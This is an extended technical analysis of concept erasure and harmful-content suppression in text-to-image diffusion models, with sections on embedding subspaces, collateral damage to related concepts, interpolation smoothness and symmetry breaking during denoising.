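Even a single category's subspace depends on which phrases the researchers pick. Two samples of five phrases from the same harmful category gave subspaces with an overlap of 0.34, and samples of twenty gave 0.65. Harmless categories were slightly more stable, at 0.37 and 0.73. (Two separate samples of twenty don't fit into a list of thirty, so the larger samples must have shared phrases or come from a longer list.)

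The researchers then left out one category at a time, computed a subspace from the other six, and measured how much of the omitted category's squared length it captured. The subspace captured far less of the omitted category than of the other six, and adding directions did not close the gap. Part of that gap is expected, because a subspace fits the phrases it was computed from better than new ones. Leaving out some phrases from the six categories as well would have given a fairer baseline.

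A more serious limitation of the angle test is that it compares only how phrases vary within a category, because Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average before computing the subspaces. If all harmful phrases were shifted in the same direction relative to harmless ones, the subtraction would remove that shift. The overlap could then be close to zero even though one direction separated all seven categories from harmless text. Their classifier used a single linear score and identified most harmful terms that were absent from its training data. This result is compatible with a common shift but doesn't prove one, because a linear score can also add up several separate signals.

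Pictures provide some independent evidence that the categories differ. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, tested the guidance method that Schramowski and colleagues had developed, which steers the denoiser away from a list of harmful keywords. They changed the keywords and counted harmful pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Keywords to steer away from | Harmful pictures, sexual prompts | Harmful pictures, violent prompts |
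|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

The matching keywords worked best for both sexual and violent prompts. Adding the other categories made the method much weaker on sexual prompts, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to directions that partly cancel each other. But steering away from sexual content also halved the number of harmful pictures from violent prompts, so the categories are not completely separate. Because the method acts on the denoiser's noise estimates, we can't infer from these results how the text encoder arranges the categories.

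### How many directions would an edit have to remove?

If a small subspace misses some kinds of harm, researchers can remove a larger one. Park and colleagues estimate how large it would have to be from the effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors is spread over. With σⱼ now the singular values of the matrix of phrase embeddings, it is

pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σ σₗ²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

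Here pⱼ is the share of the total variation along direction j. Variation spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. If 90% of the variation lies along one direction and 10% along another, the effective rank is about 1.4.

Individual categories of harm had an effective rank of about 22, and all 210 phrases together had an effective rank of 187. Park and colleagues conclude that a fixed edit would have to remove many directions to cover them.

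I think these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Once the average is subtracted, 30 phrases can vary in at most 29 directions and 210 phrases in at most 209, so any list of varied phrases would probably score high. Park and colleagues give no effective rank for harmless lists, so their numbers can't show whether harmful meaning is unusually spread out. Effective rank also counts every difference between the phrases. "Tax evasion" and "stabbing" differ in subject as well as in the kind of harm, and an edit doesn't have to remove the subject.

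The two values are also inconsistent under the printed formula. The effective rank of the pooled categories can be at most the sum of their separate effective ranks, plus six for the differences between the seven category averages. For seven categories at about 22 each, that limit is about 160. At least one of the values probably comes from a slightly different calculation.

### What a broader edit does to harmless terms

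To measure the damage to harmless meaning, Park and colleagues used 150 safety-adjacent phrases about combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and hunting and butchery. Their classifier wrongly flagged these phrases about eight times as often as general harmless terms such as "river" and "coffee".

Some of these errors are unavoidable with such short phrases. "Bleeding" is on both the self-harm and medical lists, and "skinning" is on both the shocking-content and butchery lists. The encoder gives the same word the same vector each time, so no edit to that vector could remove the harmful use and keep the harmless one. In a full prompt, the other words would usually show which meaning is intended.

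The classifier only shows that safety-adjacent terms lie close to harmful ones. To see what removal does to them, the researchers computed a subspace from all the harmful phrases and projected it out of each term's embedding. They then measured how similar the new vector was to the old one and how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary it kept, giving closer neighbours more weight. Harmful terms changed most, as intended, followed by safety-adjacent terms and then general harmless terms. Removing more directions damaged safety-adjacent terms more and began to affect general harmless terms too. The order was the same in T5 and in a larger CLIP encoder.

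Four made-up vectors show the trade-off between covering harmful meanings and sparing harmless ones. The first three numbers in each vector stand for nudity, wounds and weapons, and the last stands for everyday content.

| Prompt | Before | Nudity removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | (4, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
| Gory | (0, 4, 0, 3) | (0, 4, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
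| Armed assault | (0, 0, 4, 3) | (0, 0, 4, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |
| Surgery | (0, 3, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 4) |

Removing one direction from the hidden states leaves the surgery image intact but fails on two harmful prompts. Removing three directions works on all the harmful prompts, but it also erases the wounds that distinguish the surgery image from other everyday scenes.

Some of the general damage in the real test may occur because a subspace computed only from harmful phrases can include features that all text shares. This is less likely to explain why safety-adjacent terms are damaged more than other harmless terms.

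### Do matched pairs avoid the trade-off?

Park and colleagues argue that an edit should move a harmful meaning towards a harmless counterpart and apply only where the prompt calls for it. They compared three edits, each with 16 directions:

1. The first removes a subspace computed from harmful phrases and applies to every term.
2. The second uses the differences between harmful phrases and their harmless partners, and also applies to every term.
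3. The third uses differences from the categories that a term resembles, and applies only to those terms.

The third edit preserved harmless terms best and the first worst. So even with a fixed number of directions, the damage can depend on how researchers choose the directions and where they apply them.

However, the three edits may not have removed the same amount of harmful meaning, even though each used 16 directions. An edit that did nothing would preserve harmless terms perfectly, so part of the third edit's advantage may come from leaving some terms unchanged. The comparison would be more convincing if the researchers had first adjusted the edits to remove equal amounts of harmful meaning. In their image tests, the complete method, which also corrects the denoising process, did produce fewer harmful pictures than a global projection.

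The word pairs are imprecise. "Shooting" is paired with "photography" and "beating" with "drumming", so the difference between the words includes cameras or drums as well as violence. Averaging over many pairs should weaken these unrelated differences, but pairs of full prompts that differ only in the harmful detail would isolate the harmful meaning better.

These geometric measurements describe pooled embeddings of short phrases, which the denoiser in Stable Diffusion v1.4 never receives. The size of a change in these embeddings therefore might not predict how much the picture changes. Researchers have to generate pictures to learn whether removing a harmful concept also damages neighbouring ones.

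### Damage to neighbouring concepts in pictures

Most picture tests erase ordinary concepts, such as animals or cartoon characters, because classifiers can easily check whether similar concepts survive. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five erasure methods this way. For example, they erased "cat" and then asked for tigers and cheetahs. Before erasure, a CLIP classifier recognised the requested object in 85% of pictures of similar concepts. This fell to 64–66% with four of the methods. The fifth kept it at 83%, but the erased concepts were still recognisable in 42% of the pictures that asked for them, compared with 8–25% for the other four.

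Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found the same pattern among dog breeds. Four earlier methods erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever completely, but accuracy on other breeds dropped from 100% to between 43% and 61%. A fifth kept accuracy on other breeds at 74% but left the retriever recognisable in 84% of its pictures. Shi and colleagues' new method, designed to protect related concepts, reached 79% on the other breeds and left the retriever recognisable in 16% of its pictures.

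Erasing a concept can damage related concepts while failing to remove all examples of the intended one. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods on 5,056 prompts about everyday objects. Accuracy on concepts that the methods should have preserved fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops for concepts closest to the erased one. Yet erasing a broad concept such as "vehicle" often left specific examples such as cars intact. In six of the categories tested, the examples still appeared more than 80% of the time. Attributes also moved to the wrong object. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

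These results are consistent with the trade-off in the embeddings, but they don't show that the encoder causes it, since most of the methods change the denoiser. They also provide little evidence about medical or sporting prompts. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a more relevant test, which checks whether the model can still draw the 100 dictionary words closest to an erased concept. The erased concepts include "not safe for work" ones.

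### How much of the damage can a better edit avoid?

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that the choice of replacement for an erased concept strongly affects how well other concepts survive. They generated 500 pictures for each of 25 objects before and after erasure. Replacing the English springer, a dog breed, with an empty prompt damaged related breeds but left most unrelated objects unaffected. Replacing it with a similar breed, the Clumber spaniel, preserved the other concepts much better. A synonym changed the model least but failed to erase the concept. These pictures support Park and colleagues' case for moving a harmful meaning to a nearby harmless one.

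Bui and colleagues also erased "nudity" and "gun", with little effect on most of the 25 objects. This is only mildly reassuring, because the objects included churches, trombones and garbage trucks, none of which is closely related to nudity or guns. Swimwear and hunting scenes would be harder tests.

The choice of direction matters as well. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, edit the values in the denoiser's cross-attention layers, which carry what each token contributes to the picture. They replace the target's own direction t with

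d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where the M rows of B are the values of concepts to keep and γ controls how strongly the formula protects them. Suppose t is (3, 4), with the second number standing for a general cartoon style, and one concept to keep is (0, 2). With γ = 1, d becomes (3, 0.8). Projecting out t would move the kept vector by 1.6 units, while projecting out d moves it by only about 0.5.

When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, their direction erased him slightly better than the raw one and did less damage to all five other concepts they tested. For Mickey Mouse, the difference from the original pictures, measured by FID, was 4.43 with their direction and 5.72 with the raw one. So some of the damage to other concepts comes from a poorly chosen direction. But when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, their direction erased Mickey less effectively than the raw one. This may be because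 an edit that protects what Mickey shares with other cartoons leaves enough information to draw him.

*OrthoEraser* (2026) probably has the same limit. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find harmless features coupled with the harmful ones, then keeps its edit perpendicular to those harmless features. This protects them, but any harmful meaning in the same directions also stays.

### When harm is part of the composition

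Better directions can't solve every problem with composition, because two concepts can be unrelated in language and still look alike. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes the risk of "visual entanglement" in methods that learn from reference images, where erasing one concept may suppress unrelated ones with a similar shape or pose. Comparing the words' embeddings might not reveal this risk.

Harmful concepts may be especially hard to isolate within a picture. Moon and colleagues tested whether an edited model still draws the other things a prompt mentions, but they left out "not safe for work" concepts because these tend to influence the whole prompt and would confound the results. Their test therefore doesn't show how much of an otherwise harmless scene survives when an edit removes its harmful part.

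Comparing three pictures made with the same seed would help here: one from "a beautiful nude woman", one from the same prompt with the harmful direction suppressed, and one from the harmless rewrite "a beautiful woman". If the third picture also shows her turned around or framed from the shoulders up, the denoiser composes clothed and nude figures differently, and even a perfectly selective edit to the text vectors would change the composition. If the third picture keeps the original pose and the second doesn't, the edit has probably disturbed something other than nudity.

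## Does a smooth change in the text vectors give a smooth change in the picture?

If a nude figure suddenly turns around as the text vectors change smoothly, the cause might be specific to nudity, or image generators might respond unevenly to any change in the vectors. Experiments with harmless prompts help distinguish these explanations. If the picture jumps when a researcher moves the conditioning embedding from "a truck" to "a cat" in small steps, harmful content can't be the cause of that jump.

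The usual method is linear interpolation. If A and B are the conditioning embeddings of the two prompts, the intermediate embedding is

(1 − w)A + wB

where w rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The encoder processes only the two original prompts, and the vectors between them move evenly by construction. If the seed is fixed, any unevenness in the pictures therefore arises after the encoder.

### Small steps and uneven progress

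Deckers, Peters and Potthast (2023) observed in *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* that small changes to an embedding lead to small changes in the picture's pixels, visible content and style. They illustrated this with a selected example but did not measure smoothness.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Attention Interpolation for Text-to-Image Diffusion* and found uneven transitions. They drew random pairs from ten everyday categories, such as trucks and cats, and generated pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4 at w = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They compared neighbouring pictures using LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look. The largest of the four gaps was often much larger than the average of the other three.

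In a longer test with seven pictures per sequence, they computed a smoothness score, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the gaps, a measure of how unequal they are. Equal gaps would score 1. Text interpolation scored 0.75 for the everyday categories and 0.74 for longer captions. A sequence would score about 0.75 if one of its six gaps were three and a half times as large as each of the others.

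The two findings are compatible, because a change can be continuous and still happen mostly in one place. Suppose the picture's progress from truck to cat follows the curve

p(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(w − 0.5)))

A step of 0.001 in w never changes p by more than 0.01, yet p rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55. A change that looks continuous in tiny steps would therefore look like a jump to a researcher comparing only five pictures. The abrupt change that Wang and colleagues saw just above β = 0.68 could also be a steep slope, and finer steps in β would help to show whether it is.

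According to He and colleagues, text interpolation works well for related prompts, such as a dog and a cat, but may fail for less related ones.

They also gave the two ends of each sequence different starting noise and interpolated the noise along with the text. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Diffusion*, found that small changes to the noise alone can cause visible jumps in Stable Diffusion, so the noise may account for some of the unevenness, but probably not all of it. In another of He and colleagues' tests, which used a photo-editing method called EDICT, every picture in a sequence started from the same noise. Text interpolation scored only 0.60, the score a sequence would get if one gap were between six and seven times as large as each of the others. The prompts were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but fixing the noise evidently doesn't guarantee an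 even sequence.

### Where the layout comes from

He et al. noticed that the intermediate pictures often had a different layout from both end pictures. They suspected the cause was self-attention, the operation that lets each patch of the unfinished image draw on the other patches. Its queries, keys and values all come from the image, not from the text.

To test this, they generated pairs of pictures, such as a cat wearing sunglasses and a dog wearing sunglasses. They then regenerated the dog picture with keys and values copied from the cat run, either in every self-attention layer or in every cross-attention layer. They blurred the pictures to remove fine detail and compared their layouts. Over 100 trials, the self-attention swap reproduced the other picture's layout almost exactly, and the cross-attention swap did not.

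An edit to the text vectors directly changes only the keys and values in cross-attention. He et al. conclude that interpolating these alone constrains the layout too weakly, so their method also interpolates self-attention.

However, the test doesn't show that text has little influence on layout when the seed is fixed. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the keys and values in cross-attention depend only on the conditioning embedding, so replacing all of them amounts to replacing the prompt. It follows from the attention formula that if both runs had started from the same noise, the cross-attention swap would have reproduced the cat picture exactly. The runs must therefore have had different seeds, and the self-attention swap carried over the effects of the cat run's noise as well as its prompt. The test does show that one prompt can produce different layouts from different noise.

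Text can affect the layout indirectly. Each cross-attention layer adds information from the text to the image's features, and the next self-attention layer computes its keys and values from those features. The early denoising steps matter most. He et al. generated pictures in 25 steps and switched the prompt from a dog to a car partway through. The final picture still showed a dog when only the first five steps used the dog prompt and the other twenty used the car prompt.

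The edit by Wang and colleagues is active from the first denoising step, so it can influence the image's layout before the layout settles. *FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the unedited prompt for the first few steps and only then applying its edit. Running the suppression experiment with the same delay would show whether the woman's change of pose depends on editing the early steps.

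### The route between two prompts

Linear interpolation also changes the length of the vectors. The point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71, while the original vectors have length 1. Deckers and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion produces corrupted pictures or unwanted artefacts when an embedding's length is outside a certain range.

Spherical interpolation avoids this by moving along an arc:

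[sin((1 − w)θ) · A + sin(wθ) · B] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between A and B. In the example, the halfway point becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. A simpler repair is to interpolate linearly and then rescale the result to length 1, but this makes the steps uneven. As w rises in quarters, the rescaled vector turns by 18, 27, 27 and 18 degrees, whereas the spherical one turns by 22.5 degrees each time.

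Vector length is probably less of a problem for the edit by Wang and colleagues. Their subtraction often shortens a head's contribution, but the encoder normalises each token's vector after the last layer, restoring it to roughly its usual length. An edit to the encoder's output comes after this normalisation, so any change it makes to the length is not corrected.

The route also depends on which tokens the researcher pairs. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, cross-attention adds up contributions from all 77 rows of the conditioning embedding, so shuffling the rows leaves the picture unchanged. Ordinary interpolation still moves each row of A towards the row of B in the same position. Suppose A has the rows (0, 0) and (4, 0), and B has the rows (4, 1) and (0, 1). Halfway along, both rows are (2, 0.5), so the two tokens are identical. Pairing each row with its nearest counterpart instead gives (0,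 0.5) and (4, 0.5).

In *Which Way from B to A*, Karris, Flores and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 10,000 pairs of photo captions with a fixed seed. They measured the average LPIPS difference between neighbouring pictures under three pairings: the ordinary one, a random one and the "optimal transport" one, which minimises the total squared distance between paired rows. The optimal pairing gave significantly lower differences than the ordinary one at the six highest of ten levels of caption similarity, but not at the four lowest. In some selected examples, the other pairings produced objects that appeared in neither end picture.

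This is good evidence that the route affects which pictures appear along the way, but it is weak evidence about jumps, because a sequence that shows the same truck for a long time and then turns into a cat in one step can have a very low average difference. *Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (2026) applies a related idea to the newer generators FIBO and Flux2, matching tokens by meaning before interpolating.

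### Uneven response in attribute sliders

Suppression has no second prompt to move towards. Its closest harmless counterpart is an attribute slider, a control that makes a face smile more or a scene look more wintry. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, build one from a mean difference between contrasting prompts:

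E′ = E + αd

Here E is the encoder's output for the chosen tokens, d is the direction scaled to length one, and α is the strength. Equal steps in α move the embedding by equal amounts, but weak steering changes the picture very little, and strong steering changes things it should leave alone. Ekin and Gandelsman therefore search for a usable range of α and respace the steps within it. Their program generates pictures at several strengths, moves the strengths closer together where neighbouring pictures differ most, and inserts new strengths into large gaps. This takes an average of about 14 pictures per prompt.

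Their results also suggest a risk in editing every token, as Wang and colleagues do. Steering only the relevant tokens produced a picture at a DreamSim perceptual distance of 0.20 from the original, while steering all tokens increased the distance to 0.34 and caused the picture's content to drift.

The continuity score that Ekin and Gandelsman propose can't rule out jumps. It measures whether the intended attribute changes at the same steps as the picture as a whole, so a slider would get a perfect score even if both changed entirely in one step.

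Sliders that don't edit text can also change the picture unevenly. Ezra and colleagues' sliders change the denoiser's noise estimates, and equal steps still give unequal progress. The strength at which an attribute stops increasing also varies between concepts. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, choosing the range and spacing of strengths for each concept raised their overall quality score from 3.04 to 3.56. In their tests, a slider that edits text embeddings was almost exactly as uneven as their own, scoring 0.285 against 0.283 on their measure, where 0 is perfectly even.

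Some text-based sliders don't consistently strengthen the attribute as the setting increases. *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested sliders on 285 edits with eight positions each. Two AI judges compared pictures from neighbouring positions and picked the one that showed the edit more strongly. With a text-steering method, they picked the picture with the higher setting only about half the time, although ties counted as failures.

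*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) used a more objective test, comparing the brightness of the left and right halves of a picture to see whether a slider moved the light sideways. A slider based on CLIP text embeddings changed the lighting in a consistent order for only 18.4% of 553 prompts on the SDXL image generator. A slider trained directly on the brightness measurement did so for 98.9%. The text-defined method of Ezra and colleagues reached 26.2% on SDXL but 98.2% on FLUX, so the result depends heavily on the generator.

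In the suppression experiment, β is therefore a poor measure of how much the picture has visibly changed. At β = 0.68, much more or much less than 68% of the visible change could have occurred.

### Equal steps in β inside the encoder

Wang and colleagues make their edit inside the encoder, so equal steps in β might not move the conditioning embedding by equal amounts. The picture could therefore change unevenly even if the denoiser responded evenly.

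One reason is that edits accumulate across layers. Suppose a head in the first layer writes a harmful component into a token's vector, and heads in the second and third layers each copy it in turn. If the program recomputes the scores, it multiplies the component by (1 − β) at each head. At β = 0.5, only an eighth remains after three heads, so most of the change happens early in β's range.

Normalisation can have the opposite effect. It rescales each vector before the next operation, so the direction of the vector matters more than its length. Take the earlier state (4, 3), with its harm score of 4.8, and treat it as a token's whole hidden state:

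| β | Length | Angle from the fully suppressed state | Turn since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 74° | – |
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 69° | 5° |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 60° | 9° |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 41° | 19° |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0° | 41° |

The direction barely changes at first and then turns quickly, which resembles the long stable stretch in the sexual example. But the effect is this strong only because harm makes up most of the vector. If the harm score were 1 and the rest of the vector had length 5, the direction would turn by about 3 degrees in every row. This case may be more realistic, since a real hidden state contains much besides harm.

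Softmax is a third source of uneven change. Suppose an attention head divides its weight between two tokens, and the first token's match score minus the second's falls linearly from 4 at β = 0 to −4 at β = 1. The first token's weight is then 0.98, 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.02 at β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so more than three quarters of the change happens in the middle half of the range.

These examples are inferred from the arithmetic, not measured in CLIP. The closest support comes from Zarei and colleagues, who scale a small set of added weights throughout an image-editing model. They note that after many layers the output depends on the scale in a highly nonlinear way, and that large added weights can make the model behave like a switch. When they trained the model to keep the intermediate steps even, its overall slider score rose from 0.72 to 0.81. Their model generates images, so the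 effect could be much larger or smaller in a text encoder.

Researchers could easily save the conditioning embedding at each β and measure the distance between neighbouring ones. A sudden large change just above 0.68 would suggest that the encoder contributes to the jump. If the embedding changed evenly there, the denoiser would be the more likely source.

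## Can the image generator turn a small edit into a sudden change?

The latent grid is compatible with many different pictures at the start of denoising and holds one of them at the end. If the grid is close to the dividing line between two compositions when the composition becomes fixed, a very small change in the text vectors could determine which one results. The picture would then change suddenly even though the conditioning embedding changed evenly with β.

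### How denoising commits to one outcome

In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analyze the simplest case, where each "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1, and both are equally common. Partway through denoising, the unfinished image is θ times one of these numbers plus noise with a variance of 1 − θ². θ rises from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished image) during denoising.

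The denoiser pulls on the unfinished image the way a slope pulls on a ball. At first the landscape has a single valley, centred on 0. The curvature at 0 is proportional to

(1 − 2θ²)/(1 − θ²)² − 1/2

This is positive while θ is small and reaches zero at θ = √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64, when the noise still has a standard deviation of about 0.77. After that, 0 is a peak between two valleys, which move out to −1 and +1 as the noise disappears.

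A small push matters most around the time of the split. Well before it, the single valley pulls the image back to the centre, and well after it, the push is too weak to carry the image over the ridge. Physicists call such a split symmetry breaking, because the rules are the same for −1 and +1 but every run ends at one of them. In Raya and Ambrogioni's model, the push comes from fresh noise that the sampler adds at each step. In the suppression experiment, the seed fixes all the noise, so a change in the text could provide the push instead.

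Trained models show signs of the same split. Raya and Ambrogioni took models trained on small images, such as handwritten digits and faces, skipped the early denoising steps, and started from random noise at a later step. Image quality barely dropped up to a certain starting step and then fell sharply, as the theory predicts.

Real images have many pixels, but the argument doesn't depend on there being only one. Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation*, considers two opposite images, μ and −μ, of any size. The log-probability of an unfinished image x is

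log p(x) = −‖x‖²/(2σ²) + log cosh(α⟨μ, x⟩/σ²) + constant

where σ is the noise level and α is the fraction of the original image that remains. The second term creates the two valleys, and it depends on x only through ⟨μ, x⟩, a single number that measures how much x resembles μ. The pixels therefore switch together. In a real generator, this could make a whole composition change at once.

### When a picture's features become fixed

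A detailed picture involves many such choices. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves that if images form well-separated clusters within larger clusters, denoising settles these choices in order, starting with the broadest. Each feature becomes fixed in a narrow range of steps, called its critical window.

They looked for these windows in 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They added noise to each finished picture, denoised it again and checked which features had survived. On a scale of 500 noise steps, the share of pictures that kept the same background fell by 25% between steps 480 and 490. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between steps 470 and 490. The share that kept its colour fell less sharply, between steps 450 and 470.

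Noise step 490 is only ten steps into generation, so background and size seem to become largely fixed within the first 30 of 500 denoising steps, and colour soon afterwards. A person's apparent gender can also depend on a short stretch of denoising. In a test on portraits of laboratory technicians, which used a shorter scale of noise steps, the share that kept the same apparent gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between steps 80 and 84.

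The theorems cover only features that fall into separate groups. Li and Chen point out that many features, including colour and orientation, vary continuously. A woman turning away from the viewer is a change in orientation, so the theorems don't guarantee a jump. A jump is more likely if the model has learned few poses between facing the viewer and facing away.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, compare this commitment with another transition. At some noise levels, a denoiser can clean up a patch using only its surroundings, but at others it needs information from the whole image, which the researchers call nonlocality. They studied DiT-XL, which generates images from class labels, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image).

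The researchers let each patch use information only from nearby patches and measured how much the denoiser's estimate changed, to find the steps that need the whole image. They also compared estimates with and without the condition to find the steps where it matters. Both differences were largest around t = 0.2 in DiT-XL and close to t = 1 in Stable Diffusion 3, so the two transitions nearly coincided within each model.

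The timing was less consistent in finished pictures. When they added noise to a picture and denoised it without a condition, DiT-XL's result began to show the wrong kind of object at around t = 0.5, not 0.2. In Stable Diffusion 3, this again happened close to t = 1. So the steps where the condition changes the denoiser's estimate most are not always the steps that determine what the picture shows.

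The link with nonlocality helps explain sudden changes of pose. A pose extends across much of the picture, so the denoiser can't set it one patch at a time. In DiT-XL, restricting every step to nearby patches produced several small dogs that merged into one another.

### A model with one number

A one-dimensional model shows how a smooth edit can cause a jump. It is only an illustration and doesn't simulate Stable Diffusion. Suppose that every image is either +1, the original composition, or −1, a new one. The starting noise is so large that it hides any difference between them, and sampling is deterministic. Suppression lowers the probability of +1 evenly:

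w = 0.95 − 0.9β

Describe each seed by its quantile q, the share of possible starting values that lie below it. A seed at q = 0.30 is higher than 30% of the others. Deterministic denoising moves every starting value along its own path, and two paths can't meet, because the same rule would then carry both along the same path. On a line, paths that never meet stay in the same order. The share of images that end at −1 must be 1 − w, so these have to come from the lowest seeds. A seed ends at +1 exactly when

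q > 1 − w = 0.05 + 0.9β

| β | Probability of +1 | Seed at 0.30 | Seed at 0.60 | Seed at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.75 | 0.275 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The seed at 0.30 flips at β ≈ 0.28, and the seed at 0.60 flips at β ≈ 0.61. The seed at 0.97 keeps the original composition even at full suppression. Each flip happens in one jump, although the share of seeds at +1 falls linearly as β increases. For example, raising β from 0.277 to 0.279 lowers the probability of +1 by less than 0.2 percentage points but completely changes the image from the seed at 0.30.

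The sequences that Wang and colleagues show for two prompts are each like one column of this table. A seed at about 0.66 would reproduce the jump just above β = 0.68, but some seed would fit almost any jump, so this match isn't evidence for the model. The model predicts that the same prompt with another seed would usually jump at a different β.

Like the column of probabilities, their smooth curves for 100 prompts could hide individual jumps. The curves average over prompts rather than over seeds of one prompt.

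Unlike the model, real pictures have more than two possible compositions, and details can change gradually within each. The probability of a composition also need not fall linearly with β. If guidance made it fall steeply over a narrow range of β, most seeds would switch composition within that range.

### Do real generators behave like this?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, saw a similar pattern with harmless prompts. They moved the text embedding from a corgi to a bagel in steps of 0.05 and generated ten pictures at each step. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the share of corgis fell from 100% to zero between 0.50 and 0.65. In a transition range like this, the same embedding produced a corgi with some seeds and a bagel with others.

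The range was 0.35 to 0.65 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.60 to 0.75 in Dreamlike Photoreal, another open model. Zhao and colleagues report the share of corgis at each step, so their curves don't show whether each seed switched once or several times.

The closest match to the one-dimensional model comes from research on 3D shape generation. In *Meltdown*, Plattner, Paischer and colleagues (2026) studied generators that reconstruct a surface from a sparse set of points on it. With the seed fixed, they gradually moved 400 points on a sphere from one arrangement to another. The output remained an intact sphere for a long stretch, then broke into pieces, typically around 100, after a tiny further move.

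When they repeated this with 100 seeds, intermediate arrangements gave intact spheres for some seeds and fragments for others. The average number of pieces rose smoothly, as we would expect from the one-dimensional model.

They also traced the jump to the generator. The encoder passed on the change in the points without amplifying it. In the generator, replacing just one cross-attention output, at the first of eight denoising steps, with the output from an intact run saved the shape. In a separate set of 1,000 runs, the unfinished shapes still formed one group after the first step and began to separate into two at the second. So a small difference was already present before the split, and the following steps enlarged it.

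Plattner and colleagues ran the kind of controls that the suppression experiment lacked. They removed the directions in which the cross-attention output differed between intact and broken runs, and this saved the shape with every seed they tested. Equally large changes using random directions or noise did not save it. But copying the cross-attention output from a broken run into an intact one didn't break the shape, so that output can't be the whole cause.

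The comparison with text-to-image models is still loose, because the condition is a set of points rather than a text prompt, and because the researchers searched for arrangements that would break the shape.

A small test with faces also suggests that a gradual edit can cause a sudden change in the image. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gradually increased the influence of a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that here pushed portraits towards one person's face. With the prompts and seeds fixed, the identity in the pictures changed abruptly between settings of 0.50 and 0.75. The test used only three seeds, and its steps of 0.25 were too coarse to distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change.

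### How sharp is the boundary between two pictures?

In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) mapped the boundaries between different kinds of picture in Dreamshaper 8, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They varied the starting noise but always used the prompt "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", which leaves the subject open.

They took three random noise grids and mixed them:

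z = z₀ + a(z₁ − z₀) + b(z₂ − z₀)

where a and b each range from 0 to 1. This gives a two-dimensional map on which every point is a different starting noise. They rescaled each mixture to a normal length and generated 60,000 pictures with a deterministic 50-step sampler and a guidance scale of 5. They then repeated this with two more sets of noise grids.

To measure how fast the pictures changed across the map, they estimated the Fisher metric, which describes how easily the outputs from neighbouring points can be told apart. Distances between CLIP's image embeddings gave a rough probability that a given picture came from each point. The researchers then trained a small network to represent a function log Z(a, b) that reproduced these probabilities. The metric is the table of its second derivatives, also called its Hessian:

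g = ∇² log Z

They first tested the method on two physics models with known solutions, the Ising model of a magnet and TASEP, a model of particles hopping along a line. The method recovered the known quantities more accurately than two alternative methods.

On the Stable Diffusion maps, the metric changed abruptly along certain lines. The researchers call the areas between these lines "phases", by analogy with ice and water. Within a phase, the picture changed fairly evenly, but at one boundary it switched between a mountain and a lion.

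Zooming in on the boundary showed mountains and lions still intermingled when neighbouring points differed by only 10⁻⁵. Similar patterns reappeared down to about 10⁻⁸, the limit of the computer's 16-bit numbers. Lobashev and colleagues call the boundary fractal and conclude that the generator's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input, diverges there.

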